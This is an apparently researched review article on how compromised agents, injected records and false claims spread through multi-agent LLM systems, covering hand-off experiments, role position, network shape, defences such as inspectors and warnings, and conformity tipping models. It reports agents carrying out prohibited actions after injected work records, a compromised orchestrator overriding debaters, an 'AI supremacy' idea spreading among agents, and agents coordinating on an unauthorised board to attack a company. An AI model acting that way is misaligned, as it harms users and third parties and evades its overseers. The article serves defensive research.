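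Their experiment measured the second probability on 20 simulated workplace tasks, counting a run as harmful only if the agent carried out a prohibited action. On normal tasks, four models did so in 0 to 5% of runs. When the researchers injected a record of unfinished work that was already heading towards the violation and told the agent to continue, the rate was 40 to 95%. When they asked directly for the same action, the rate was 10 to 90%, and it was lower for every model than after injection.

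With adoption at 40%, an affected agent would have to pass its work to more than 2.5 others on average for R to exceed 1. At 95%, it would need to pass it to slightly more than one. This assumes that every misbehaving agent passes on material as likely to cause misbehaviour as what it received, which nobody has shown. Wu and colleagues tested a single hand-off, and they did not observe a multi-step outbreak or measure R. With 20 runs per condition, their 0% result on normal tasks is also compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

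Partial records led to harm much less often. Given a shortened record, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the record still contained a complete proposed action. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused harm in 85% of runs with the full record and in none of 60 runs with partial records. However, it never completed the task safely in those 60 runs, which either timed out or ended with the task unresolved. A summary that kept the topic but dropped the action might therefore stop the spread.

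It is also unclear how the OpenAI agents in the motivating incident learned of the unauthorised message board they used to coordinate. An investigation cited by Wu and colleagues counted about 1,200 participants, of whom some 700 took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents may have learned of the board from one another, found it independently, or found it through shared inputs.

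Xie and colleagues followed an error through whole groups. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that went on to use it. In five of six popular frameworks for building agent groups, the error reached every agent, even where some were assigned to review the others' work. The epidemic model fitted the resulting curves closely, with recovery between 0 and 2.5% per round. However, the researchers estimated β and δ from those same curves, so the fit shows that the model can describe such a cascade but doesn't test whether it can predict one. They call the growth condition a heuristic.

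When similar errors reached the same frameworks as ordinary messages, plainly stated false claims ended up in the group's final product in close to 0% of tasks in nearly all settings, and in 47% at most. Claims made to look credible ended up there in 77 to 100% of tasks in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32 to 52%. Group size and network were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from how readily agents accepted the claim. A reproduction number applies to a particular message in a particular group, so we can infer little about a rumour from a high number for an error in an agent's own instructions.

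### Most chains are short

Misinformation can also enter a group with no malicious agents. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three agents in a debate a passage containing a false fact relevant to the question. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three answers produced separately with the same exposure to the false fact. The fixed-share labelling experiment lacked this comparison, but this study made it at only one group size.

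With one misled agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. Two honest agents usually outvoted the third without changing its mind. In separate debates among five agents, only 10 to 36% of the misled agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Recovery was slow, but so was the spread. A lone misled agent caused 0.17 to 0.53 switches to its answer per debate, which is the nearest thing in these experiments to a measured reproduction number, and it is below 1. (With only two agents left to convince, it could not have been very high.)

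Honest agents that disagreed with the misled agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of a dissenting honest agent. The misled agent caused more switches because it disagreed more often. Its influence also depended on when it spoke. Others adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last but in 0 to 17% when it spoke first, so a constant *a* is a crude approximation even in a group of three.

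Claims also spread less easily when agents have to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that encourage agents to spread them, using teams of six coding agents. They counted an agent as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. Ideas that had spread well when the first agent could message everyone did poorly when it could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. An idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

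A harmful claim can become less persuasive with distance from its source and still reach more agents over time. *VirusCascade* (2026) examined a recommender system in which agents represent users and items. After one user's agent began to push a claim, 33.6% of the users who shared an item with it adopted the claim, compared with 25.8% of those one step further away and 6.7% of those beyond that. The cumulative rate of acceptance still rose from 2% to 38% over five rounds, because the claim could spread by many routes.

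*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows how much the spread of harmful content depends on whether it survives each step. It studies assistants that never talk to each other but read documents that other assistants have written. When the assistants had to pass on harmful content by themselves, they summarised, paraphrased or left out parts of it, and it degraded with every step. The main experiments avoided this loss. In larger simulated settings, the content reached 60 to 80% of agents, in chains of up to eight steps, even with the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna. This is the clearest multi-step spread in any of these studies, but it occurred where s was kept artificially high.

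### When rewording removes harm and when it preserves it

Rewording a message removes harm that lies in its wording. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewritings, using six models. Rude and disrespectful language fell quickly to almost nothing. Models are trained to avoid such language, and each rewriting is another chance for them to remove it. The effect was stronger when the models were free to continue the text than when they had to rephrase it without changing its meaning. Paraphrasing can also remove wording tuned to make an item easy for a memory search to find, because that wording adds nothing to the meaning.

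A model has much less reason to change a false claim in polite language. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a news story about library renovations through chains of 100 agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. On average, 34% of the story's 26 tracked details survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps, and the story shrank from 195 words to about 50. The core remained, with the name of the city surviving in every chain and the sum of money in most. Half of the hedges were gone after one step, and quotations lasted only one to three steps.

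A falsehood at the core of a message may thus remain after the doubts that came with it are gone. In a second experiment, ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and after 100 steps all of them expressed about the same moderate confidence. This tones down exaggerated claims, but it also makes a tentative rumour sound more reliable than it did at the start. People rated texts from the ends of such chains as more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

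Rewording may help a harmful claim get past an agent that would have rejected the original. *Corrupting Ties* found signs of this in a ring of agents. The study suggests that agents may recognise an explicit bias that comes straight from its source but miss a paraphrase passed on by another agent. Xie and colleagues note that an agent can rely on a false premise without stating it, so a search for the original words will undercount the agents that have adopted the premise.

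False claims can also be lost as they are passed on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated texts and found that longer chains and more complex mixtures of languages and models generally distorted them more. A minor false figure in the ninth sentence of a report will probably disappear. But hedges and sources disappear within the first few steps, well before the central claim does, so even a short chain can turn "one agent suspects" into a statement of fact.

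## Why one compromised agent in the right position can be enough

In many groups, the agents have different jobs. For example, one drafts an answer, another checks it and a third decides what the user sees. Vote counts and reproduction numbers mostly don't account for these differences. The harmful share α is the fraction of agents that are compromised, whatever their jobs, so it predicts little about such a group.

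In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built two groups of four agents on the model Qwen3-8B and compromised each role in turn. One group is a chain in which a Solver answers the user's request, a Verifier looks for errors, a Corrector repairs them and a Decider issues the final answer. The other is a hierarchy in which three Analyzers work separately and a Synthesizer combines their analyses. A compromised agent keeps its role but runs on a version of the model that rarely refuses harmful requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of 159 harmful requests for which a classifier judges the group's final answer harmful.

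| Group | Compromised agents | Harmful share α | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 0% | 17.6% |
| Chain | Verifier, Corrector or Decider | 25% | 18.9–20.8% |
| Chain | Solver | 25% | 42.8% |
| Chain | Verifier, Corrector and Decider | 75% | 40.9% |
| Hierarchy | None | 0% | 19.5% |
| Hierarchy | One Analyzer | 25% | 22.6–27.0% |
| Hierarchy | Synthesizer | 25% | 52.8% |

With one agent in four compromised, the rate ranged from 19% to 53%, depending on which agent it was. A compromised Solver did about as much damage as the other three agents in the chain combined. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the Solver and the other single agents is too large to be chance.

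The Decider and the Synthesizer both write the final answer, but only the Synthesizer did much harm, so control of the final answer is not always enough. Perhaps a Decider that receives refusals from three other agents in a row tends to repeat them, whereas a Synthesizer's role is to choose between analyses.

An agent that controls the whole process can do more harm than several compromised debaters. In the *MADBench* debates, the orchestrator assigns the work and writes the final answer. When Liu and colleagues compromised it, all of the group's correct answers became wrong, compared with 28% when three of the five debaters colluded. They had told the orchestrator to ignore the debaters and return a wrong answer, so it didn't need to persuade anyone.

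### One false report in four structures

Suppose a group is deciding whether to buy from a supplier, and a compromised agent reports that the supplier's expired safety certificate is valid.

In a **flat discussion**, all agents answer the same question and read each other's answers. The false report is one answer among several, and some of the other agents may have looked up the certificate themselves. Adding honest agents dilutes the false report unless they copy it.

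In a **chain**, a researcher passes the report to an analyst, who passes an assessment to a writer. If each of m later agents independently caught the error with probability c, the error would survive with probability (1 − c)^m. With c = 0.3, that is 70% after one check, 34% after three and 12% after six. A longer chain is therefore safer if the checks are independent, but not if all the later agents overlook the same thing or cannot look up the certificate.

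In a hierarchy, the top agent can correct a false report from below if several workers do the same subtask, because it can compare their reports. If the top agent itself is compromised, it can tell every worker to treat the certificate as valid, or it can ignore what they find.

In a **pipeline ending in one combining agent**, each worker investigates something different. For example, one checks prices, another checks delivery times, and only the compromised agent checks the certificate. The combining agent has no other report on the certificate to compare with this one, so even in a group of twenty, all its information on that question comes from a compromised agent.

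Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse position with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists use to describe how opinions change in groups. In a simplified version, an agent's belief after each round is

g × (its initial belief) + (1 − g) × (the average belief of the agents it hears from),

where g is the weight it keeps on its initial belief. The full model also gives weight to the agent's most recent belief and allows it to trust some neighbours more than others.

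Suppose one compromised agent always holds the false belief at strength 1, and the honest agents start at 0. In a flat group, the honest agents' beliefs settle at (1 − g) / (1 + g(N − 2)), which falls as N grows. In a star, all the other agents exchange messages only with a central hub. If the hub is compromised, their beliefs settle at 1 − g, whatever the size of the group. The table shows the average final belief of the honest agents when g = 0.2.

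| Group size | Flat group | Star, compromised agent at the edge | Star, compromised hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

In the same network, one compromised agent's influence can fade as the group grows or stay constant, depending on where the agent is. Abedini and colleagues found that the full model closely matched discussions among language models in flat and star-shaped groups. A single agent could take over if it was stubborn and persuasive enough.

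### Adding honest agents around a key role

Chen and colleagues also ran a fixed-number experiment, in which they varied the size of the group but always put one compromised agent in the most damaging role (the Solver in the chain or the Synthesizer in the hierarchy). The table shows how many percentage points that agent added to the attack success rate, compared with an otherwise identical group of honest agents.

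| Group size | Harmful share α | Increase in chain | Increase in hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14.5 | – |
| 3 | 33% | 20.1 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 20% | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 17% | 18.9 | 23.9 |
| 7 | 14% | 32.1 | – |
| 8 | 12.5% | – | 28.3 |

The effect did not shrink as the group grew. In the chain, the increase was 14.5 points with two agents and 32 with seven. In the hierarchy, it was 26 points with three agents and 28 with eight. If the effect had been proportional to the share of compromised agents, the increase would have fallen to about 4 points in the larger chain and 10 in the larger hierarchy.

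There is no clear evidence that the effect grows either. Straight lines fitted to the results rise by 2.3 points per added agent in the chain and fall by 0.3 in the hierarchy. Each increase has a standard error of about five points if the runs are independent, so neither slope clearly differs from zero.

The instructions may explain why extra reviewers helped so little. Chen and colleagues told the Verifier to check whether the answer addressed the question, used the right method and had correct algebra, units and signs. A complete and accurate answer to a harmful request passes all those checks. Adding reviewers with similar instructions would not make the chain safer, because none of them would be checking for harm.

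The size test covers one small model and one set of requests. A four-agent chain on the even smaller Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect, with the rate rising from 13.8% to 48.4%. But on JailbreakBench, which measures whether the group complies rather than whether its answer is harmful, the four-agent hierarchy complied with 89% of requests both with and without a compromised Synthesizer. The same model alone complied with only 44%, so dividing the work among honest agents had already removed most of the refusals that a compromised agent could have prevented.

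### A combining agent with only one report

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when the final agent depends on another agent's reading of a passage. They wrote questions about fictional passages so no model could answer from general knowledge. In a pipeline of three agents, an attacker argued for a false answer, a worker wrote a report, and a combining agent answered from the report without seeing the passage or the attack.

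Five models were tested as the combining agent: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an honest worker, they made no errors in 780 trials. With a worker exposed to the attacker, each was wrong in 95 to 98% of trials. The attacker misled the worker in 757 trials, and the combining agent repeated the error in 751 of them.

The combining agents had only one report to work from, so the experiment does not test how well they weigh conflicting evidence. When Wang and Mannby also gave them the original passage, the combining agents again made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still misled. They were able to answer correctly but had lacked the evidence earlier.

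The same thing happened, less often, in two commercial coding products. Wang and Mannby put false records among files that also held the genuine record. In Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the false answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and to 75 when it relied on reports from the weaker Haiku 4.5. In Codex, with a different false record, GPT-5.6-sol gave the false answer to none of the questions when it worked alone, and to 44 when it relied on a weaker model. When the helper was as strong as the lead model, there were almost no errors (0 and 1), so delegation alone was not enough to cause the failures.

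Haiku's reports often left out a reason to doubt the false record. When Opus 5 read the record itself, it noticed in all 180 trials that details of the record's origin were missing. Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 trials. Hedges and sources are lost in a similar way when text is reworded repeatedly, but here the warning was often lost in a single hand-off. Opus 5 still gave the false answer after 21 of the 96 reports that included the warning.

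Delegation also made little difference when the lead model was already easy to fool or when both models resisted. One kind of false record misled Codex on 172 of 180 questions without delegation and on all 180 with it, while another misled it on none either way. Delegation is most dangerous when a strong agent would catch a falsehood itself but has a weaker agent read the evidence.

### Which structures lose least

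Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems for writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. On average, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains. (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 9.2% and 12.1% for the two methods.)

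The number of agents did not explain this order. One of the chains had five agents, so only 20% of its agents were harmful, whereas one of the flat groups had two agents, so 50% were. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

However, the faulty agent in these comparisons never produced the final output. The ranking therefore applies to hierarchies with a faulty worker, and it is consistent with the more recent results of Chen and colleagues. In their hierarchy, one compromised Analyzer raised the attack success rate by only 3 to 8 points, while a compromised Synthesizer raised it by 33.

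In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues moved the fault to the agents that assign tasks, and coding scores fell by a further 4 to 5 points in both systems tested. With only 164 programming problems, differences that small could be due to chance. All their results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

Hierarchies did much worse than flat groups when messages were disrupted. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed, delayed or damaged messages between honest agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat groups completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. Almost all of this advantage came from runs where the fault hit the message carrying evidence to the deciding agent. Flat groups often had another route for that evidence, while chains and hierarchies didn't, so having a second route seems to matter more than whether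 a group is called a hierarchy.

The shape of the network also matters when all agents answer the same question. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put one attacker among six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, another older model, and measured the honest agents' accuracy after ten rounds of discussion. Before the discussion, the honest agents answered 93 to 95% of factual questions correctly.

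| Network | Average share of incoming messages sent by the attacker | Final accuracy, facts | Final accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Binary tree | 17% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Ring | 20% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Fully connected | 20% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Star | 33% | 66.8% | 84.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected groups are more vulnerable. But the fully connected group came second on facts and first on maths, so connectivity alone cannot explain the results. Their published network statistics match an attacker placed at one end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. The statistics also imply that the star's outer agents were linked in a ring.

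The second column of the table is calculated from those positions. The attacker wrote a tenth of an average honest agent's incoming messages in the chain, but a third in the star. Apart from the tree, accuracy on facts falls as this share rises. The experiment may therefore have measured the attacker's position as much as the shape of the network. (These chains run in both directions and every agent can answer alone, unlike the Solver's chain, where everyone works on the first agent's draft.)

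Adding honest agents to the star did not steadily improve their accuracy on facts, which was 66.8% with five honest agents, 74.9% with seven and 71.1% with nine. False facts also spread much more easily than open prejudice. After ten rounds, honest agents still recognised biased statements at least 99.8% of the time.

These studies use different tasks, models and kinds of fault, so their results are hard to combine into one ranking. A 2026 survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, still lists as an open question what effect the number, position and coordination of compromised agents have in different structures.

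### Checks, sources and warnings

A group can make harm fade without adding members. Checking messages makes a falsehood less likely to survive a hand-off, and access to the original source makes a listener less likely to adopt it. Both lower the reproduction number R. If an inspector stopped half of all false messages, R in the earlier example would drop from 1.35 to about 0.68, and each outbreak would die out. Warnings also make listeners less likely to adopt a falsehood, but they may make them less likely to believe true messages too.

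Huang and colleagues tested two checks, separately and together. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an agent, the Inspector, that read and corrected all messages. In one three-agent coding chain, a faulty agent reduced the proportion of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two checks together raised it to 75.0%. This recovered 96.4% of the lost performance, the highest figure in the study. The Inspector alone raised the proportion to 74.4%, and the challenges alone raised it to 70.7%.

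The checks barely reduced accuracy when no agent was faulty, but an Inspector needs extra computing for every message. The Inspector is also in a key position, because if compromised it could rewrite every message in the group.

The timing of a check also matters. Rahman and colleagues tested defences against a single compromised specialist in a financial system. The most effective one compared the specialist's output with the record of its work before the orchestrator read the output. Defences limited to the compromised agent or the entry point prevented less harm.

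Giving the final agent the original source prevented every failure in Wang and Mannby's three-agent pipeline. In a separate test with a real coding product, the lead agent was wrong in 15 of 40 trials without a defence. Requiring the helper to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between the two defences could easily be due to chance. When the lead agent read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 trials, but it had to do the reading that delegation was meant to avoid.

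Such a test counts only harmful errors, so it misses any cooperation lost because of a warning. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) also measured the effect on cooperation. The researchers simulated a laboratory run by seven agents and sent a malicious instruction to one of them. They measured robustness as the percentage of runs that avoided the harmful outcome, and cooperation as the percentage of unusual but harmless requests that agents accepted.

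| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to refuse suspicious requests | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning to refuse and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Example memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Example memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Warnings made the group safer by about 11 points but reduced cooperation by 26 to 35. Giving agents an invented memory of safely handling a malicious request provided similar protection without that loss. An example may help an agent tell malicious requests from odd ones, whereas a general warning casts doubt on both.

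These averages cover five older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, whose results differed widely. Warnings made GPT-3.5 less robust, and one version of GPT-4o accepted only 17 to 26% of harmless requests after a warning, down from 92%. Peigné and colleagues never sent the malicious instruction to the laboratory's manager or to the agent that operated its robot. The defences may work less well when an attacker starts from one of those positions.

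Abedini and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their model, where agents that hold more firmly to their initial beliefs resist a compromised neighbour but find it harder to reach agreement. They instead let agents reduce their trust in particular neighbours during the discussion, which limited manipulation in their tests while preserving cooperation. This is harder when an agent has only one source for a fact, because it has no other report to compare it with.

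Chen and colleagues trained all the agents on the outcome of the group's work to make the agents themselves safer. The attack success rate fell from 42.8% to 25.2% in the chain with a compromised Solver, and from 52.8% to 26.4% in the hierarchy with a compromised Synthesizer. Maths scores hardly changed, but refusals of safe requests rose from 6.4% to 10.4% in the chain and from 8.4% to 13.6% in the hierarchy. The training included the compromised agent, so part of the improvement probably came from repairing it, which an attacker who kept control of that agent would not allow.

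## Conformity and the share at which a group tips

A compromised agent in a key role can mislead a group by controlling what the others see. In a group without special roles, an agent can still influence the others by never changing its position, because language models tend to adopt the position they see others holding. This tendency is called conformity. If enough agents are stubborn, the rest of the group switches to their side. The proportion of stubborn agents at which this happens is the tipping share.

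### Measuring conformity

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured conformity in nine language models, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, but a few were trivial, such as cats and dogs. The groups usually had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the positions of all the others and asked it to choose between the two opinions. The agent had no memory of its earlier answers.

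They describe the state of a group by its collective opinion,

m = (N_A − N_B) / N,

with N_A standing for the supporters of opinion A and N_B for those of opinion B. If everyone supports A, m = 1, and if everyone supports B, m = −1. An even split gives m = 0, and m = −0.8 means that 90% support B.

De Marzo and colleagues then estimated how often an agent chose A at each value of m. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the results fitted one formula:

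P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P(m) rises from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. β measures conformity. At β = 0 an agent answers at random regardless of the others' opinions, and the higher β is, the more closely it follows the majority. h is the model's own leaning, positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B.

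For example, suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. If the other agents are evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If 90% support B, it chooses A about 6% of the time. A mild leaning can therefore decide the outcome when opinion is divided, but it has little effect against a large majority.

### How a group gets stuck against its leaning

Physicists use the same formula to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. De Marzo and colleagues used this theory to work out when a group can stay on the side it is biased against.

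Count an answer of A as 1 and an answer of B as −1. The average answer from an agent that updates is then P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. If this is higher than m, new answers favour A more than the ones they replace, and the group drifts towards A. If it is lower than m, the group drifts towards B. The group can therefore settle only where

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

The left side of this equation is a straight line, and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the curve crosses the line once, and the group always ends up on the side it leans towards. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the curve crosses the line three times. The two outer crossings are stable, and a group drifts towards one or the other depending on which side of the middle crossing it is on.

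With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the crossings are at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. So if more than about 60% of the agents start out supporting B, the group tends to settle with more than 95% supporting B, even though every agent leans towards A.

A stronger leaning shifts the curve until the crossings on the wrong side merge and disappear. At that point the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope: β(1 − m²) = 1, or |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the equation gives the strongest leaning against which a group can still be stuck:

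h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the boundary is about 0.27.

The experiments agreed well with this theory. When groups running on Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification if the agents started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with it. Groups running on the same model always returned to renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at the start. On the gender question, groups running on Llama 3.1 8B also always returned to the option that model leaned towards.

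More than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the prediction on 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of its agents against the group's leaning. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state collective misalignment. They mean only that the group is misaligned with its own leaning, as when a group that leans towards cats settles on dogs.

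### How many stubborn agents it takes

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which always supported the same opinion. They measure the number of these as a ratio,

z = (number of stubborn agents) / (number of ordinary agents).

The harmful share α counts stubborn agents as part of the group, so it equals z / (1 + z). With 10 stubborn agents and 50 ordinary ones, z is 20% and α is 16.7%.

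An ordinary agent reacts to every agent it sees, stubborn or not. If all the stubborn agents support B, the overall opinion it sees is M = (m − z) / (1 + z), where m now covers only the ordinary agents. Their opinions settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)].

Suppose the group starts on side A. As stubborn agents join, the stable point on that side moves down and the dividing point moves up. When they meet, both disappear and the group slides to B. At the meeting point the curve again only touches the line, which gives two conditions:

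1 / (1 − m) = artanh(m) + β(1 − h)

z = β(1 − m²) − 1.

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the first condition gives m ≈ 0.599. The second then gives z = 2 × (1 − 0.358) − 1 ≈ 0.28, a tipping share of about 22%. With no leaning (h = 0), m ≈ 0.637 and z ≈ 0.19, a tipping share of about 16%. In a group with 50 ordinary agents, tipping therefore takes 15 stubborn agents with the leaning and 10 without it.

A group may tip with little warning. At the tipping point in the first case, 80% of the ordinary agents still support the original position. Adding one more stubborn agent can then move nearly all of them away from it, even though earlier stubborn agents had moved only a few.

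The table gives the tipping share for three levels of conformity. The last column gives the share of stubborn agents at which a group stuck against a leaning of 0.1 tips back.

| Conformity β | Strongest leaning at which a group can be stuck | Tipping share, no leaning | Tipping share against a leaning of 0.1 | Tipping share towards a leaning of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
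| 2 | 0.27 | 15.9% | 22.1% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 24.3% | 30.1% | 18.6% |

Stronger conformity makes a group harder to tip, because each ordinary agent also follows the other ordinary agents. But it makes a group harder to bring back once it has tipped, and groups can get stuck in a behaviour even when their agents lean more strongly against it. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones of the same family, and they expect the problem to get worse as models improve. Their formula suggests a more mixed result, in which small minorities would take over less often but their takeovers would last longer.

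### Switches that outlast the stubborn agents

If a group can get stuck on an answer it leans against, it does not need the stubborn agents to stay there once they have tipped it. De Marzo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B and the gender question by adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, making up 41% of the combined group. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. No agent remembered the episode, but each new answer followed a majority that the stubborn agents had helped to create.

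On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents did not cause a lasting switch, even though they made up 82% of the group. When the stubborn agents left, the ordinary agents returned to their original position, because they leaned towards it too strongly to stay stuck in another one.

These two tests show only whether a switch lasts. To find how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group, the researchers changed their number in small steps, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The groups kept their position well past the point where the stubborn agents changed sides, then switched abruptly. On average across models, the observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones. However, the researchers seem to have allowed only about one update per ordinary agent at each step, so some groups may have switched late because they had too little time to settle.

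In some cases, fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough to tip a group of 50 or more. De Marzo and colleagues say this happens for opinions deep inside the region where groups can get stuck. But their formula gives the lowest tipping shares where agents conform only weakly or already lean towards the stubborn agents' side.

### What changes as the group grows

The formula for the tipping share does not include group size, so if β and h stay the same, whether a group tips depends on the proportion of stubborn agents rather than their number.

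A fixed number of stubborn agents therefore cannot tip a group once enough ordinary agents have joined. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, five stubborn agents who oppose the group's leaning can tip a group of up to 22 agents. They make up 21.7% of a group of 23, just below the tipping share, and 5% of a group of 100. In both of these groups, the ordinary agents mostly keep their original position. This effect, called toxicity disappearance, happens abruptly as the group grows.

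The share of stubborn agents needed to tip a group does not depend on the group's size. Stubborn agents can tip a group of 20 or 20,000 if they make up 25% of it. At 15%, they are too few in either group, although the small one might still tip by chance. It has few ordinary agents, so a short run of unusual answers can carry them past the dividing point. In the large group, many agents would have to give unusual answers at once.

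For the same reason, a large group is less likely to recover by chance once it has tipped, so size can make harm more persistent without making it easier to cause. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, enlarging a stuck group from 50 to 100 ordinary agents makes the expected wait for a chance recovery more than 2,000 times longer.

Group size may also change conformity (β) and the leaning (h). De Marzo and colleagues measured three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly, while the leaning tended to weaken. They suggest that a longer list of other agents' positions makes the model's own preference count for less. Both changes make it easier for a group to stay stuck. However, higher conformity raises the tipping share, while halving the leaning from 0.1 to 0.05 with β = 2 lowers it from 22% to 19%.

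### Conventions in groups that meet in pairs

In De Marzo and colleagues' study, agents see the whole group at once, whereas in the naming game, a standard test of how conventions form, they meet in random pairs. Each agent chooses a word without seeing its partner's choice, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

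Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used this game to study stubborn agents, which they call a committed minority. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one of two letters, then added agents that always chose the other. Most groups had 24 agents, but one model's groups had 48. They counted a convention as overturned when agents matched on the new letter in 95% of recent meetings.

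The share of stubborn agents needed to tip a group ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67% (16 agents in 24). For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a tipping share of about 25% in a similar experiment with people, and 10 to 40% in theoretical models.

The share of stubborn agents needed to tip a group depended on the language model and on which letter the group already used. Groups that start without memories usually settle on one letter more often than the other, and overturning this stronger convention took more stubborn agents. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker letter even without stubborn agents. In most of these tests the researchers allowed 30 rounds for the switch, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

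*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* used the same game to study where such collective preferences come from and how they depend on group size. The groups contained no compromised agents. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers asked each of four models how likely it was to choose each word in every possible memory state. With two words and a memory of five meetings, there are 1,365 states. They then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups in which the models answered directly.

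Interaction could amplify a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where the model had none. For example, a single Llama 3.1 70B agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent, or even a group of four, would have given the wrong prediction for a larger group.

The outcome also became more predictable as groups grew. In small groups, a word that is popular early by chance can fill most agents' memories and win. In large groups, these early differences average out, and the way agents react to their memories decides the result. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% with increasing group size. The size at which the winner became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups,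 however, never settled between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

A larger group can amplify a tendency even when nobody has tampered with the group. If agents' reactions to one another slightly favour a harmful convention, a group that adopts it only occasionally when small can become certain to adopt it as it grows. The harmful convention disappears with growth if those reactions slightly favour a harmless one instead.

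The tipping share can also change with group size, at least in small groups. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that it could rise or fall as groups grew, depending on the model and the words, before levelling off. Once it levels off, a fixed share of stubborn agents has the same effect however large the group is.

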